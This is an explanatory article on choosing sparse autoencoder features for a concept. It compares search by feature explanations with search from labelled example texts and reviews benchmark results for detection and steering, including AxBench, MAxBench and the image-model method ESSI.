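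The choice of negative texts matters at least as much as the formula. None of the four negative texts in the example mentions a factory. If "The car maker closed its engine plant" replaced "He paid the bill" and A's activation on it were 10, A's AUC would fall to 0.63, and its difference of means would be 2.50, still higher than B's.

Small sets of example texts also let some features separate the two groups by chance. If every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features gave each text a random value, about 65 would rank all five texts about plants above five other texts. With ten texts of each kind, the expected number is below 0.1. Real features are inactive on most texts, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many texts are enough.

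### Searching with a single text

Neuronpedia's inference search is a version of this method that needs only one text and no labels. Users can restrict the list of features to certain layers or sort it by the summed activation on chosen tokens. Neuronpedia's documentation gives an example with a text about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. Sorting by the tokens of the title put a feature that activates on "Great" first, so sorting by the tokens that name a thing does not guarantee that the top feature represents that thing.

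*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a second search that lists the most active features for each token. By default, it ranks features by how many tokens they are active on. For a passage about Magna Carta, the top feature was active on 14 tokens, and its explanation was about historical references. This search covers one SAE at a time, so the user has to choose a layer first.

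Without negative texts, features that are active on almost everything can crowd out the relevant ones. Neuronpedia therefore lets users hide the start-of-text token and any feature whose density, the share of tokens on which it is active, exceeds a threshold. The density filter partly makes up for the missing negatives, but the right threshold depends on the concept. Lin raised the threshold to search for a feature for words that start with z, expecting it to be active more often than a feature for "zebra". The search found a candidate in a Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to reduce problems such as absorption. The feature activated on all 427 words starting with z in Lin's test list, but the list contained no words with other first letters, so the test could not show whether the feature also activates on those.

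### Explanations and labelled texts compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared features chosen by their explanations with features chosen using example texts. They used SAEs at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they sampled 500 explanations from Neuronpedia and treated each as a concept. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept.

The first variant, called SAE, detects a concept using the feature that Neuronpedia lists under the explanation for that concept. It involves no search, so it tests only whether the feature responds to what its explanation describes.

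The second variant, SAE-A, ignores which feature each explanation was written for. Wu and colleagues took 144 training texts per concept, half of them with the concept, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They chose the feature with the highest AUC. The table gives averages over the four layers. The difference-of-means method in the third row, which uses no SAE, computes a direction by taking the model's average activation vector on texts with the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it.

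| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature assigned by its explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference of means, without an SAE | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

For many concepts, the SAE contained a feature that separated the texts much better than the one Neuronpedia listed under the explanation. This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations often lead to the wrong feature, or at least not the best one.

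The size of the gap depends on the texts, however. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ones without it, so a feature that responds to GPT-4o mini's style could do well in the selection. The evaluation texts partly guard against this because they include hard negatives in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense. But counting words worked almost as well as using the selected features, and Wu and colleagues attribute the success of word counting to statistical biases in generated text. A score of 0.917 therefore does not prove that the selected features represent the concepts.

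The selected features were better at detection than the assigned ones but scored slightly lower on steering. Wu and colleagues blame the poor performance of SAEs partly on Neuronpedia's explanations, which they say focus too much on single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. That is plausible for detection, but the SAE-A result suggests that more accurate descriptions of what activates a feature would not be enough to fix steering.

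### Results since AxBench

Later work has narrowed the gap in steering, mainly by choosing features and concepts together. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, with users' own tags as labels. For Gemma 2 9B, they counted a feature as detecting a tag in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and chose the share that worked best. They scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of the F1 score calculated as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand.

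Under that assumption, false activations lower the score sharply. A feature that is active on every baseball post and on 1% of the others scores only 0.17, although its AUC would be nearly perfect. The criterion therefore avoids the base-rate problem that makes balanced tests so easy to pass. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs.

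On several forums, these pairs had steering scores close to that of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 on the same model in Wu and colleagues' study. Prompting scored higher. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features that matched a tag well usually also made the model write about it. This differs from the SAE-A result.

These 50 pairs are the best of a very large number of possible pairs, though, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts at random. The experiment shows that SAEs contain features that both detect and produce a concept, but not that someone who starts with a particular concept will find such a feature. The tags are also simpler than many of Neuronpedia's explanations, which probably made the task easier, since prompting scored higher with them too.

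*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studied broad concepts with many members, such as animals, plants and days of the week, in newer models including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. GPT-5 wrote sentences that end in a member of the concept, and the researchers read the activations just before that last word. They then chose up to 16 SAE features by their Matthews correlation with the concept. The chosen features are therefore good at signalling that a plant, for example, is about to be named, which may not be the same as detecting a plant in text.

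The MAxBench score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the three AxBench ratings with a rating for how many different members of the concept the steered model mentions. Across the six concepts on Gemma 3 1B, SAE features scored 0.99, about the same as prompting (0.98). The best methods, which steer towards the average activation for the concept and vary the result around it, scored nearly 1.6. The table shows the scores for days of the week on all four models.

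| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Factor analysis around the concept's average | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

SAE features did about as well as a single difference-of-means direction on three of the four models, but they did not match prompting on any of them. The steering method may have lowered the features' scores. The researchers multiplied the selected decoder directions by random coefficients centred on zero, so about half the coefficients would be negative and would push the model away from the feature. The same problem affects the difference-of-means direction. Appapogu and colleagues found that centring the other methods on zero also made them much worse, so the low scores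 are weak evidence that the selection chose the wrong features. Their benchmark also has no detection test and no features chosen by explanation, so it adds no evidence to the comparison between 0.695 and 0.917.

### Choosing how many features to keep

A ranking does not determine where to stop. Appapogu and colleagues tried several fixed numbers of features, whereas Baker's ESSI sets the number separately for each concept. The method works on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, with SAEs that have 5,120 features each. It selects features in four steps:

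1. **Label the activations.** The generator makes 25 images of each of 20 objects, such as birds and towers. A segmentation model marks where the object is. Each patch of the image then counts as inside or outside the object.
2. **Rank the features.** For the object "bird", ESSI averages each feature's activation over the bird regions and divides it by the total for all features. It does the same for the regions of the other 19 objects and subtracts the second share from the first. A feature with 6% of the activation on birds and 1% on other objects scores 0.05.
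3. **Train a probe on all the features.** The probe learns to distinguish patches inside the birds from patches outside them. Baker measures its accuracy on a fifth of the images, which he sets aside before training.
4. **Find the smallest sufficient set.** A probe that uses only the top k features has to reach 95% of the full probe's accuracy. If the full probe scores 0.96, the target is 0.912. ESSI tries k = 32 first, then a smaller number if that is enough or a larger one if it is not, and so on. It needs at most seven probes to choose among 64 values of k, though this shortcut assumes that adding features never lowers accuracy. If no set reaches the target, ESSI keeps the maximum of 64.

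The fourth step could stop too early because the probe compares birds with their backgrounds, while the ranking compares them with other objects. A few features may be enough to separate a bird from the sky behind it without covering everything that distinguishes a bird from a horse.

Baker tested the selected features by removing objects from images and inserting them into others. The removal score is the average of the share of images from which the target object has disappeared and the share of images of other objects that remain recognisable, so leaving every image unchanged would score about 0.5. The table compares ESSI with adaptive thresholding, which repeatedly trains a probe and drops the least useful features, and with SAeUron, which generates images to test many settings. The removal strength comes either from a probe (automatic) or from trying several values on generated images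 (searched).

| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Operations to select features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 27.8 trillion |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 250,000 trillion |

With the automatic strength, ESSI's selection takes about one nine-thousandth of SAeUron's operations per concept, but removal is somewhat worse. Searching for the strength adds 30,600 trillion operations. With that search included for both methods, ESSI scores 0.911 on removal and uses about one-eighth as many operations as SAeUron, which scores 0.960. For insertion, ESSI got the highest score of any combination when it reused the searched strength, but it scored below both other methods with the automatic one.

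The scores behind these averages also varied widely between objects. With the automatic strength, ESSI's removal score was 1.00 for butterflies, frogs and waterfalls, 0.51 for birds and 0.50 for the sea. Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for language models in 2023, takes the same amount of computation and did almost as well as ESSI with the automatic strength. ESSI's ranking method may therefore matter less than using probes instead of generated images.

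Baker tested ESSI only on images, so how well it would work on text is an open question. The ranking and the 95% rule don't require images, and in a language model, labels for the tokens that refer to plants could replace the masks. But unlabelled tokens that follow a labelled one would count as negatives, even though they may still carry information about plants.

### Known and unknown concepts

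All of these tests start with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it as the answer beforehand, even if the idea itself is familiar. For example, someone who asks what makes people click on headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

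Peng and colleagues argue that other methods have an advantage for known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on SAE features has less to work with. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues' results fit this, as do those of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on the original activations for 113 detection tasks. Unlike these other methods, an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite SAEs' success in finding concepts that predict engagement with headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and in finding which concepts a model represents while it writes a poem or adds numbers.

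The first part of the argument has since weakened. Arad and colleagues' output-score filter raised SAE scores on AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen later got steering results close to those of fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues themselves mention increasingly positive results for known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues and of SAeUron, and do not claim that SAEs are useless for such concepts. But prompting still steers language models better than SAEs do.

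Peng and colleagues' distinction does not remove the second part's reliance on explanations. In the headline example, the researcher ranks features by how well they predict clicks, which is the same calculation as before with clicks as the label, and then reads the top feature's explanation to learn what it represents. If the explanation is wrong, the discovery is wrong too. The researcher can guard against this by having a judge model mark which new headlines contain the concept named in the explanation, and checking whether those headlines get more clicks. If they do, the finding holds whatever the feature responds to. This kind of check can't support a claim about what a model represents while it writes a poem, because that claim is about the feature itself.

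### When to use which

For a concept that is easy to illustrate, the evidence favours searching with examples over searching with explanations. A dataset is also less of an obstacle than it used to be, since Wu and colleagues' 144 training texts cost less than one cent per concept. The bigger risk is that the texts with the concept differ from those without it in some other way, as Wu and colleagues' did in who wrote them. A comparison of this kind produced the reasoning features discussed earlier, which turned out to respond to phrases such as "let's". Having the same model write both sets on matched subjects, and including near misses such as engine plants, removes the most obvious differences.

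Labelled texts also weaken the case for using an SAE if the only aim is to detect the concept. In Wu and colleagues' test, the difference of means detected concepts better than the best single feature, and it requires no SAE. A feature is worth the small loss in accuracy when someone wants to inspect the detector, for example by reading the passages that activate it across a whole corpus.

Explanation search is more useful at the start, when the searcher is not yet sure what to look for. A single phrase is enough to search every layer at once, and the results can include features that nobody would have written examples for. A search for "plant" might return a feature about crop diseases, which would rank low in a contrast between garden sentences and unrelated ones. Explanation search also helps with concepts that are hard to illustrate, because it needs no examples.

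The two methods produce different errors, so it is worth running both before choosing a feature. A researcher can take the ten features whose explanations are closest to the concept and the ten that best separate the examples, then compare all of them on new texts. If the same feature ranks first in both lists, a careless explanation or a quirk of the dataset is unlikely to be the reason. If the best feature appears only in the second list, its top-activating passages should show whether the explainer missed the concept or the examples had something else in common.
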